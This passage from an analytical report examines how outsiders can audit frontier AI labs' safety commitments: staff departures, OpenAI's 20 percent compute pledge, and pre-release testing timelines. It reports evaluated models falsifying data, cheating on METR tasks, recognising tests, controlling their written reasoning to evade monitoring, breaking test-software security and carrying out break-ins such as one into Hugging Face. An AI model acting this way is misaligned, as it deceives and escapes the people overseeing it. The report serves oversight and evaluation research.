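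Neither ratio describes any particular lab. In the week that Anthropic measured, it used about 16 times as much research compute on other work as on safety. That ratio can't be compared with the other two either, but it compares amounts of the same resource within one company.

### Departures

Safety researchers and other staff at frontier labs leave fairly often. SignalFire (2025) measured how many employees hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still at the same company two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Nolan reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026) that the research firm Zeki Data instead measured how many researchers and engineers a lab hires for each one it loses.

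| Lab | Still there after two years | Implied loss per year | Hires per departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 (2025) |

The last column is easy to misread because it divides hires by departures, so it depends on how fast a lab is hiring. If two labs of 1,000 people each lose 50, both have lost 5 percent of their staff, but the one that hires 1,100 scores 22 and the one that hires 100 scores 2. The retention figures are a better baseline, though they cover all kinds of staff and predate the intense competition for staff in 2026.

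OpenAI is the only lab for which there is even a rough count of safety staff. Longterm Wiki counts about 14 departures in 2024 from a safety research staff of around 30. At OpenAI's general attrition rate of 18 percent a year, about five would have left. This large difference supports the view that something was wrong at OpenAI that year, but it depends on the staff estimate of 30. If the company had 100 safety staff under a broader definition like Kolter's, 14 departures in a year would have been normal.

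According to the newsletter Obsolete, the senior people who left OpenAI included Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who both left in May 2024, the alignment lead John Schulman, the safety lead Lilian Weng, and Miles Brundage, who advised on readiness for human-level AI. OpenAI dissolved Brundage's team after he left.

Counting departures misses people who stay at the company but stop working on safety. OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, the head of its Preparedness team, to work on AI reasoning in July 2024. One former senior employee described him as, at one point, the only person in a safety role there with any real power. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the role in early 2025 and became an intern on a healthcare team. OpenAI told Obsolete that it had brought safety governance under one internal committee and spread the preparedness work across several teams. That may have been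 a sensible reorganisation.

Counting safety departures across the industry can overstate its losses, because some people who leave one lab join another. Schulman went from OpenAI to Anthropic. Dylan Scandinaro, a safety researcher, left Anthropic in early 2026 and went to lead preparedness at OpenAI, as NeuronFeed reported. Around the same time, Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned with a warning that the world was in peril. PC Gamer listed both Scandinaro and Sharma among a run of departures.

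SpaceXAI has had heavy turnover. Wayt's *The SpaceXAI Exodus* reports that more than 50 researchers and engineers left after SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, some of them fired or laid off. Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety, also left that month, according to The Daily Beast's *Musk's Hitler-Loving Chatbot Maker Hit by Exodus of Top Staff*. With a safety team of two or three, a departure rate would mean very little. Former staff's accounts are more informative. One told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", a remark The Decoder repeated. Others complained that xAI was stuck catching up with its rivals, and several left to start companies with money from the merger.

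Current and former Google DeepMind staff gave Nolan mostly ordinary reasons for the recent exits, including higher pay elsewhere, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. None of the data separates safety researchers from other staff at DeepMind or Meta. There seem to be no usable figures on either group for the Chinese labs.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The best-known resignation of 2026 would not appear in a count of safety departures, because Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, not safety. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. When he quit Anthropic in September, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself. According to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns* (2026), Coxon said that OpenAI's staff had not taken the stakes to heart, while Anthropic's understood them but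 raced anyway because they believed no rival would be as careful.

Coxon's charge is serious, but it isn't that safety work comes late or gets too few resources. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, not fake. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. His evidence about Anthropic covers only four months.

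Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still had equity in OpenAI. Giving up that much money is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but it doesn't make his forecast more accurate.

A low departure rate can't show that safety staff are satisfied, because not everyone who is worried leaves. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone, and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that employees are more concerned the more senior they are. Both stayed at Anthropic. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs had signed a letter asking for ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. Worried employees may stay because they think they can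 do more good inside, or because they are waiting for their shares.

Resignation statements are most useful when they contain something an auditor can check, such as a refused request for chips, a skipped test, or a dated decision. Sharma's resignation letter, which Intelligibberish quoted, described how often he had watched people struggle to act on their values. That is a reason for an auditor to interview him, but it includes no details to verify. Even a candid insider may not know much. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was so closed off that they could never tell what the company had promised or whether it had followed through.

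### Published research

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) estimates safety's share of published research without relying on insiders. In January, Finke collected the titles and dates of 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. A Gemini model estimated from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded the safety probability to yes or no, then fitted a curve for each lab to see how safety's share changed over time.

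The result went against the labs' reputations. OpenAI's share was rising. Google DeepMind's seemed to be rising slightly, though much of its output concerned applications and experimental capabilities. Anthropic's was clearly falling, and Finke suggested that someone judging OpenAI and Anthropic only by their recent output might rank them equally.

The ranking is less reliable than the trends. The confidence intervals for the labs overlap or nearly do, and OpenAI's curve is based on about six posts a year. A short blog post counts as much as a major paper. The count also missed many of Anthropic's safety posts, which appear only on a separate alignment blog. Finke offers another innocent explanation for Anthropic's decline: the people building products such as Claude Code have begun to publish more.

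A bigger problem is that labs publish much of their safety work and keep most of their frontier capability work secret. Suppose a lab completes 1,000 research projects, 60 on safety and 940 on capability, so safety's true share is 6 percent. If the lab publishes half of its safety projects as 30 papers, safety's share of the published work depends almost entirely on how much capability work the lab publishes.

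| Capability projects published | Capability papers | Safety papers | Safety's published share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 470 | 30 | 6% |
| 25% | 235 | 30 | 11% |
| 10% | 94 | 30 | 24% |
| 5% | 47 | 30 | 39% |

In the last row, the lab publishes safety work at ten times the rate of capability work, and safety's share of its papers is more than six times its share of projects. The odds of a paper being about safety (30 to 47) are exactly ten times the odds for a project (60 to 940). The calculation also works in reverse. When 39 percent of a lab's papers concern safety, safety's share of projects is 39 percent if the lab publishes both kinds of work at the same rate, about 24 percent if it publishes safety work at twice the rate of capability work, and 6 percent at ten times the rate.

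Secrecy can also distort trends. If the lab moved from the third row to the fourth, its published share would rise from 24 to 39 percent with no change in its research. This effect could explain part of OpenAI's rise, and the reverse could explain Anthropic's fall, if Anthropic published more of its product research on the blog.

Google DeepMind's work in biology and other sciences has the opposite effect, lowering safety's share of its publications, because a lab can publish such work without helping rivals build better chatbots. If the hypothetical lab in the last row also published 150 science papers, safety's share would drop from 39 to 13 percent, with no change in its work on frontier models.

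DeepMind has also tightened its publication rules. Nolan cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that the lab had introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Holding back capability papers would make safety's share of published research look larger. But the Financial Times also reported that the new review made it harder to publish work exposing weaknesses in the company's products, which could include safety research. Finke had also heard from safety researchers at DeepMind who found it harder to get permission to publish. To correct for these effects, an auditor would need the lab's internal list of finished projects, published and unpublished.

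## The Superalignment pledge: what happened to a promised 20 percent of compute

The best-known numerical promise an AI lab has made about safety work is OpenAI's pledge in July 2023 to spend 20 percent of its compute on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. More than three years later, outsiders still can't tell whether OpenAI has kept it, even though a number the lab chose itself should be easier to check than a headcount. The main reason is how the company worded the pledge.

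### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI made the pledge on 5 July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment*, which announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. They gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems. They planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, test whether they could trust it, and then use vast amounts of compute to run it on the harder problem of aligning superintelligence.

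In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Filan (2023) asked why OpenAI chose 20 percent. Leike answered that the company wanted a number large enough to show it was serious but small enough that it could still train frontier models.

OpenAI's announcement states the promise twice, in slightly different words. The summary at the top says OpenAI is starting the team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, OpenAI dedicates the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" over the next four years. It describes the new team as its main research bet on that problem but expects many teams to contribute. It also says the team's work is in addition to its existing work on the safety of current models.

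Leike explained that "secured to date" meant the compute OpenAI could already use plus what it had on order, so the promise covered a fixed amount. When Filan asked whether alignment would get the same share of any compute OpenAI acquired later, Leike replied that it depended on how things went.

Some short descriptions of the pledge left out its 2023 cut-off. Wiblin, introducing his interview with Leike on the 80,000 Hours podcast that summer, said OpenAI would be giving the project over 20 percent of its computational resources, though in the interview he read out the exact wording and asked what would happen as compute grew. Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, described a pledge of 20 percent of the company's computing resources to the team.

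### Working out what 20 percent meant

Knowing which chips the 20 percent applied to doesn't settle how much compute OpenAI owed, because a chip can run for years. The pledge could mean giving alignment a fifth of the 2023 chips for all four years, or the equivalent of one year's use of that fifth, spread over four years.

Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute in July 2023 and its capacity then tripled every year. If all the orders arrived at once, it would have 100 units running in the first year and 2,700 in the fourth. The table counts unit-years, meaning one unit running for one year.

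| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's whole capacity | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 4,000 | 100% |
| 20% of capacity as it grows | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 800 | 20% |
| 20% of the 2023 stock every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 2% |
| 5% of the 2023 stock every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.5% |
| Mostly in the last year | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 | 0.5% |

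The largest total is 40 times the smallest. The words "secured to date" in the announcement rule out the growing version, although the shorter descriptions suggest it. The other three versions all fit the announcement. Using OpenAI's entire capacity, the smallest total would have taken 73 days in 2023 and would take less than three days by the fourth year.

The pledge's effect also depends on which work it covered. Suppose existing safety work already used 10 of the 100 units. If the pledge covered only new work on superintelligence, safety's total would rise to 30 units in the first year. If it covered all safety work, OpenAI could reach 20 by adding 10. The existing work may have been substantial, since Leike told Filan that aligning OpenAI's current models had become a project for probably more than a hundred people on other teams, compared with about 20 on his own.

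### What the team received

In May 2024, Fortune published *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), an investigation based on accounts from about six people familiar with the team. It reported that the team never got close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute in between. According to the sources, leaders routinely refused the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and other executives, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

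One source told Kahn that nobody had ever explained to the team how to calculate the 20 percent, so the team didn't know how much compute to expect. The pledge could have meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of it in the fourth.

Five sources said the worst shortages came after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back after a staff revolt. Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman, never returned to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about chips. Another source told Kahn that the problems had existed from the start. If that is right, the power struggle can't explain the whole shortfall.

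All of Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time put former employees' equity at risk if they criticised the company. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's requests for comment. OODA Loop published a similar account from a member of the team, who may have been one of Kahn's sources.

According to Tech Brew's summary of a 2026 New Yorker investigation, the team got only around 1 to 2 percent of compute, on the oldest hardware. That is far below the first-year amount for most of the readings in the table, but it fits the schedule that leaves most of the compute to the last year. The summary doesn't specify the total behind these percentages. If it was OpenAI's capacity at the time, and that capacity was tripling yearly, 2 percent after ten months would equal about 5 of the original 100 units, enough for the 5-percent-a-year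 reading.

A slow start is defensible. Leike told Wiblin in 2023 that no existing alignment method was ready to simply run at scale, and he told Filan that the team still had to work out how to use the compute wisely. Twenty people could have wasted much of it in their first six months. But this doesn't explain why leaders refused requests from a team so far below its promised share. Leike had expected a good plan to get him more compute than the original 20 percent. OpenAI could let an auditor read the rejected requests, which would show whether the plans were poor or management had other priorities.

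### The departures and the end of the team

Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in mid-May 2024. Fortune (2024) quoted Sutskever as confident that the company would build artificial general intelligence that was "both safe and beneficial". Leike, however, wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time and had reached a breaking point. As part of that broader disagreement, he complained that his team had sometimes struggled for compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

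OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said it had begun integrating the work more deeply into its research teams weeks earlier. If so, OpenAI was already reorganising the team before Leike resigned.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and promised to keep raising the level of safety work. Kahn describes their approach as putting much more weight on testing models in development than on theoretical ways of making future models safe. This is a defensible research strategy, but OpenAI had promised the compute for a problem that did not exist yet, and it was moving away from that problem ten months into a four-year commitment.

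### OpenAI's explanation

In July 2024, five US senators wrote to OpenAI about its safety practices (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They first asked whether the company planned to honour its commitment to give 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research. If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking. They asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no.

In a reply reported in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024), OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the company would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years. He kept the 2023 limit, referring to compute OpenAI "had secured", but described the purpose as AI safety and maintained that the commitment had always covered work across the company. Altman then posted a shorter version, which NDTV reproduced. It left out the limit, so it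 reads like a promise of a fifth of all OpenAI's compute.

OpenAI is right that it never promised all the compute to one team. In the original announcement, it said it expected many teams to contribute. Leike also told Wiblin, well before the dispute, that the compute was for solving the problem and "not necessarily for this particular team". Critics who say OpenAI pledged the 20 percent to the Superalignment team are overstating the pledge, although the announcement's summary is easy to read that way.

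In its announcement, OpenAI promised the compute for superintelligence alignment, which it distinguished from work on current models, misuse and other risks. This makes the broader claim that the pledge covered all safety work much harder to accept. Filtering ChatGPT's answers or testing the next release for dangerous capabilities is useful safety work, but OpenAI didn't promise the compute for it.

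This difference could decide whether OpenAI keeps its promise, because the four years don't end until July 2027. The 20 percent overhead for monitoring that Constantin reported is unrelated to the pledge. But if monitoring counts, the base is the 2023 stock, and capacity has tripled every year, then monitoring 4 percent of OpenAI's compute for one year at that overhead would satisfy the smallest reading. OpenAI could then truthfully report that it had kept the promise by its own definition, without giving any more compute to the research it announced in 2023.

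The evidence that OpenAI gave the team far less compute than it needed is strong, even allowing for the anonymous sources. But it does not show that OpenAI broke the pledge as written, because a promise to spend compute over four years, with no schedule, is very hard to break in the first year.

### What became of the safety teams

OpenAI kept reorganising its safety staff after Superalignment ended. In September 2024 it created a mission alignment team under Joshua Achiam. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls this team Superalignment's successor, but it had seven employees and a different job. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, it was meant to promote the company's mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. OpenAI broke up the team in early 2026 and made Achiam its "chief futurist".

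When the head of the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, stepped down in 2025, OpenAI moved to a more dispersed structure. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that the company published a new version of its safety framework shortly after the reporter contacted it for comment.

In July 2026, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, made a larger change, putting the safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head. Chen told staff that the change would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches.

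The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July, weeks after the company's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson said in an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain. In both accounts, different senior people are responsible for different risks, so the disagreement is largely about whether this arrangement still counts as a team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, stayed at OpenAI but moved to studying AI that improves itself.

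More people left that summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Achiam, head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, as well as Heidecke.

Moving safety researchers closer to the people who build models could be an improvement. If the main complaint is that safety work comes too late, Chen's plan addresses it directly. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took this possibility seriously after the first merger in 2024, but granted that critics had good reason to be sceptical. The usual objection is that safety staff who report to a research executive have less power to delay that executive's models. Dated records of when safety staff joined a project could settle this in a way that an organisation chart can't.

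The mergers have made the 20 percent harder to check. A separate team has its own line in the quarterly compute budget. Once its members join larger research groups, someone has to separate their computing jobs from everyone else's, using definitions that OpenAI has not published for this pledge.

### How to write a pledge that outsiders can check

No other frontier lab seems to have made a comparable compute pledge. Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese labs therefore haven't broken one, but they deserve little credit for that. Anthropic's 6 percent figure measures one past week and doesn't commit the company to anything. If any of these labs makes a pledge, a board member or regulator can check it for six things.

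| Part | OpenAI in 2023 | A checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | "Compute", with no definition | Chip-hours, converted to a standard chip |
| Base | Compute secured by July 2023, with no amount given | All research compute used in the same quarter |
| Period | Four years, with no schedule | A minimum for each quarter |
| Recipient | Superintelligence alignment, by many teams | Listed projects and a rule for what qualifies |
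| Person responsible | No one named for delivering the compute | An executive with authority over the allocation |
| Public reporting | None promised for compute | Audited use and refused requests, every quarter |

The unit would have mattered even if OpenAI had delivered the full 20 percent, since the team reportedly got the oldest hardware.

A quarterly minimum can rise over time. A new team may need a year to develop methods worth running at scale, and forcing it to use a fifth of the chips immediately would encourage waste. The lab could promise 2 percent in the first year, 8 percent in the second and 20 percent after that. Outsiders could then tell a planned slow start from a broken promise, which they couldn't do with OpenAI's pledge.

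The person responsible also needs control over the chips. Sutskever and Leike led the work, but Leike had to ask other executives for compute, and both left within a year. A pledge should name an office as well as a person, so that responsibility passes to a successor when that person leaves.

Reporting would have been fairly easy for OpenAI, since it already reviewed compute budgets every quarter. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce work inside the company to evaluate its alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Similar access could let an auditor check compute records.

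If OpenAI had promised in July 2023 to publish the team's compute within a month of each quarter's end, the first figure would have appeared by the end of October, before the board fired Altman and more than six months before Leike resigned.

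## Checking when models are tested and how long testers get

Outside testers often publish how many days they had with a model, so testing time is easier to check than compute. An auditor can combine those figures with system cards and release dates to estimate how early the testing happened. The timeline is usually incomplete because labs rarely publish when they finished training a model or when their staff began using it.

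### Reconstructing a timeline

| What to find | Where to look | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | System card, announcements about training runs | The "knowledge cutoff" is the date of the newest training data, and training continues after it |
| First staff use | System card, questions to the lab | A small trial and wide use may start weeks apart |
| Testers' access | Testers' own reports | Having access for a week doesn't mean testing for a week |
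| Version tested | Testers' reports, sometimes under a code name | An early version may behave differently from the released one |
| Release | Launch announcement | A staged release has several dates |

One measure is how long the lab had to act on the testers' findings before releasing the model. Another is how long staff widely used the model before any tests for dangerous capabilities were complete. A lab can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

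System cards also change after publication, so an auditor should keep dated copies. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revised the card to clarify, among other things, which alignment tests it had built after training. Two weeks later it corrected some health scores that came from a misconfigured test.

OpenAI released **GPT-6 Astra** on 3 September 2026. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) doesn't give an end date for training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, reports that the two-week training pause after the Hugging Face break-in covered some of Astra's training. Constantin placed that pause in August. If the interrupted training went into the released version, the finished model was at most about three weeks old at launch.

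The date when staff first used Astra is also missing. OpenAI says Astra had to pass alignment tests before internal use and then go through a restricted period before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. But the company introduced these rules after the break-in, and it paused Astra jobs that didn't comply with its new safeguards, so some jobs were already running without them. Those jobs may have been training runs or tests, so they don't prove that staff were using an unchecked model.

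Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read the model's reasoning on two of them. OpenAI doesn't say when those three days were. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, said its testing time was limited, and it couldn't complete its tests of whether Astra evades monitoring while working as an agent. The gap matters because OpenAI had found Astra harder to monitor than the model before it.

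Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. METR (2026) dated its observations 23 September, so Anthropic had an outside opinion on the model's research abilities 47 days before launch. The drawback of testing that early is that METR had a snapshot, which it later called "Model 3 Early", and Anthropic may have changed the model a good deal afterwards. METR recommends its October assessment for a fuller picture. It also discloses that Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

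Anthropic staff used Mythos 5.2 before its release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models helped its engineers complete large software migrations during prerelease testing. An auditor would have to ask which day that use began and whether the 24-hour alignment check that Anthropic introduced with Mythos Preview came first.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
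|---|---|---|
| End of training | Probably mid-August or later | Unclear |
| First staff use | Unclear | Unclear, but before 9 November |
| Outside testing | Apollo, three days, dates unclear | METR, observations dated 23 September |
| Version tested | Near-final | Early snapshot |
| Release | 3 September, in stages | 9 November |

Apollo tested for deception and METR for the ability to automate research, so the table can't show which lab tested more thoroughly. It does show that Anthropic got its findings early but on an unfinished model, while OpenAI got Apollo's findings on a nearly final model, possibly with very little time left to use them.

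### Have testing windows shrunk?

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) gives more detail. The newspaper had eight sources, all OpenAI staff or outside testers. They recalled having six months to test GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and finding some of its worrying capabilities only after two months. Some testers had less than a week to test o3, which OpenAI was about to release. The sources also complained that OpenAI sometimes tested less advanced versions than the ones it released.

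Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". OpenAI also defended its use of automated tools and its testing of near-final models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

Some testers made a similar complaint about the industry in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* in July 2026. They said they were getting days where they used to get weeks, and often shared a single connection to the model that cut them off once they reached a usage limit. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, blamed the fact that companies provide access voluntarily, arguing that testers have to stay on good terms with a company to get it.

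An auditor can check these accounts against published access times. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects these times from system cards and testers' reports. An AI model did the research and a person only spot-checked it, so it is worth checking a particular figure against the original before relying on it. The table adds three releases from September 2026. METR published its access time for two of them, Mythos 5.1 (METR 2026) and Opus 5.5 (METR 2026).

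| Model | Released | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Various | About 2.5 months (inferred) |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
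| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

Testing time appears to have fallen from months to days, but most of that fall had happened by September 2024. Since then, testing times have varied between three days and three weeks without a clear trend. METR's time with Anthropic's models rose from about one week to two. The complaints to Axios fit the time Apollo and AISI were given better than the time METR was given.

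Comparing everything with GPT-4 also exaggerates the drop. OpenAI's six months covered a programme with many outside experts, whereas most rows in the table show one organisation's access. Testers of the same model can get very different amounts of time. METR had at least 15 days for o3, while some of the newspaper's sources had less than a week, so an auditor needs the dates for every tester.

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks and testing methods. METR's two recent testing periods with Anthropic were half that long. GPT-5 comes closest to the standard, since METR got access four weeks before the release, but miclchen notes that the access may not have lasted until release day.

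The list has only one Google model, Gemini 1.5 Pro from early 2024, whose testers had "a number of weeks". It has none from Meta, SpaceXAI or the Chinese labs. The list includes only models with a published access time, so outside testers may have tested models that aren't on it.

### What testers can do in a few days

Some evidence supports OpenAI's point about automation. In one test, Apollo gave Astra a simulated research task, and Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. With only 100 runs, Apollo would have had about an 84 percent chance of missing the problem. In another 20,000 runs, the prompts explained the harm inaccurate data would cause, and Apollo found no false labels. A person reading transcripts one at a time couldn't have checked this many runs in three days.

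It also took fast access to the model. A tester limited to 2,000 runs a day would have needed 15 days for those 30,000 runs. The usage caps that testers described to Axios can limit testing as much as an earlier deadline would, so an auditor should ask how many runs a tester could do as well as how many days they had.

Automation helps much less when the right test doesn't exist yet. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the experiments it wanted would have taken too long. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, couldn't find the upper limit of the model's abilities, and concluded that it would need to develop more hard tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

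Some tests are slow even when fully automated. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra took 29 hours to break into a web browser and another 12 to adapt its attack to the official release, so a tester with three days could run that test only once.

Checking the results also takes people's time. METR (2026) received the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, but the model often cheated when METR tried to estimate its time horizon. A time horizon is roughly how long people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time.

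| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted it as failure | About 11 hours |
| Left those runs out | 71 hours (range 13 to 11,400) |
| Counted it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR didn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model probably wasn't far beyond its rivals. Another week might have let METR repair the tasks or write ones that were harder to cheat on, but running the same tasks for longer wouldn't have made the measurement robust.

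Models also notice that they are being tested. Apollo found that Astra mentioned this in 41 percent of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51 percent at the highest. Because of this and the short testing window, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. At Anthropic, the figure was 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises the company for barely estimating how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Measuring that effect requires more realistic tests, which also take time to build.

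The evidence supports the labs on repeating known tests, but not on discovering unfamiliar problems, which took two months with GPT-4.

### Two months of testing and four releases in seven weeks

Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026. It was the lab's fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. A tester who started on the first model's release day and needed two months to find a serious problem would have found it after all four models were public.

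Google may have begun testing long before each release, so the release dates can't prove that the testing was short. But four releases in seven weeks means one about every 16 days. If each model got two months of testing, testers would have to work on nearly four models at a time. A large lab might have the staff for this, but small nonprofits that test models for several labs would struggle.

Labs can reply that successive models resemble each other, so testers needn't repeat all their work each time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies partly on a comparison with Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as very low risk and which was at least as capable overall. Likewise, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Relying on an earlier model is reasonable when testers know that model well and the new one is no more capable.

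It is much riskier for a new top model. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 public on 9 July, according to Callahan in *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway*. OpenAI released Astra eight weeks later, and the two models behaved very differently.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to attack off-limits systems in a hacking test | 56% | 0% |
| Falsified data in Apollo's research task | 36% | 0.17% |
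| Broke the security of OpenAI's test software | 1 of 22 targets | 10 of 22 targets |
| Followed instructions to control its own written reasoning | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem it could solve without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The first two rows show improvements. The changes in the last two made Astra harder to monitor, and the change in the third made it more dangerous if it misbehaved. Someone who judged Astra by Sol's results would have overestimated some risks and underestimated others. An auditor could check Google's own test results to see whether the four Google models differed this much, and could ask which tests Google repeated for each one.

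### Why testing before release can still be too late

Testing can start too late even when testers get plenty of time. In 2025, METR argued that AI models need earlier testing than cars and toys, which can be tested just before sale because the main danger is to the customer. A frontier model can do harm while the lab is still its only user. It could be stolen, an employee could misuse it, or it could act on its own aims during training or internal use. Testing just before release can't prevent harm during those earlier stages, but METR still considers it necessary because it can catch the dangers that come from customers.

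Two years ago this was mostly a warning about future models, but in 2026 models under test carried out break-ins. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged running those tests without the safeguards they use on public versions, and that OpenAI had deliberately left its own off. OpenAI later concluded from retrospective tests that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. If that is right, the company's models were more dangerous inside the lab than they would have been in customers' hands, which strongly supports METR's argument.

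Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, drew the same conclusion in July. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote, because a capable misaligned model would already do damage in training or internal tests.

But the break-ins happened during testing, so running the same tests earlier would not have prevented them and might just have made them happen sooner. Labs have a good reason to turn some safeguards off. Testers can't measure how much a model knows about viruses if it refuses to discuss them, which is why SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with OpenAI's filters disabled. That reason applies to refusals and filters, but not to the monitors that watch what a model is doing or the barriers that keep it off the internet.

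The timeline should also include the date on which isolation and monitoring were working. That date should come before the first test in which the model can run programs or use a network. Otherwise, a lab could get credit for testing early while putting outsiders at risk.

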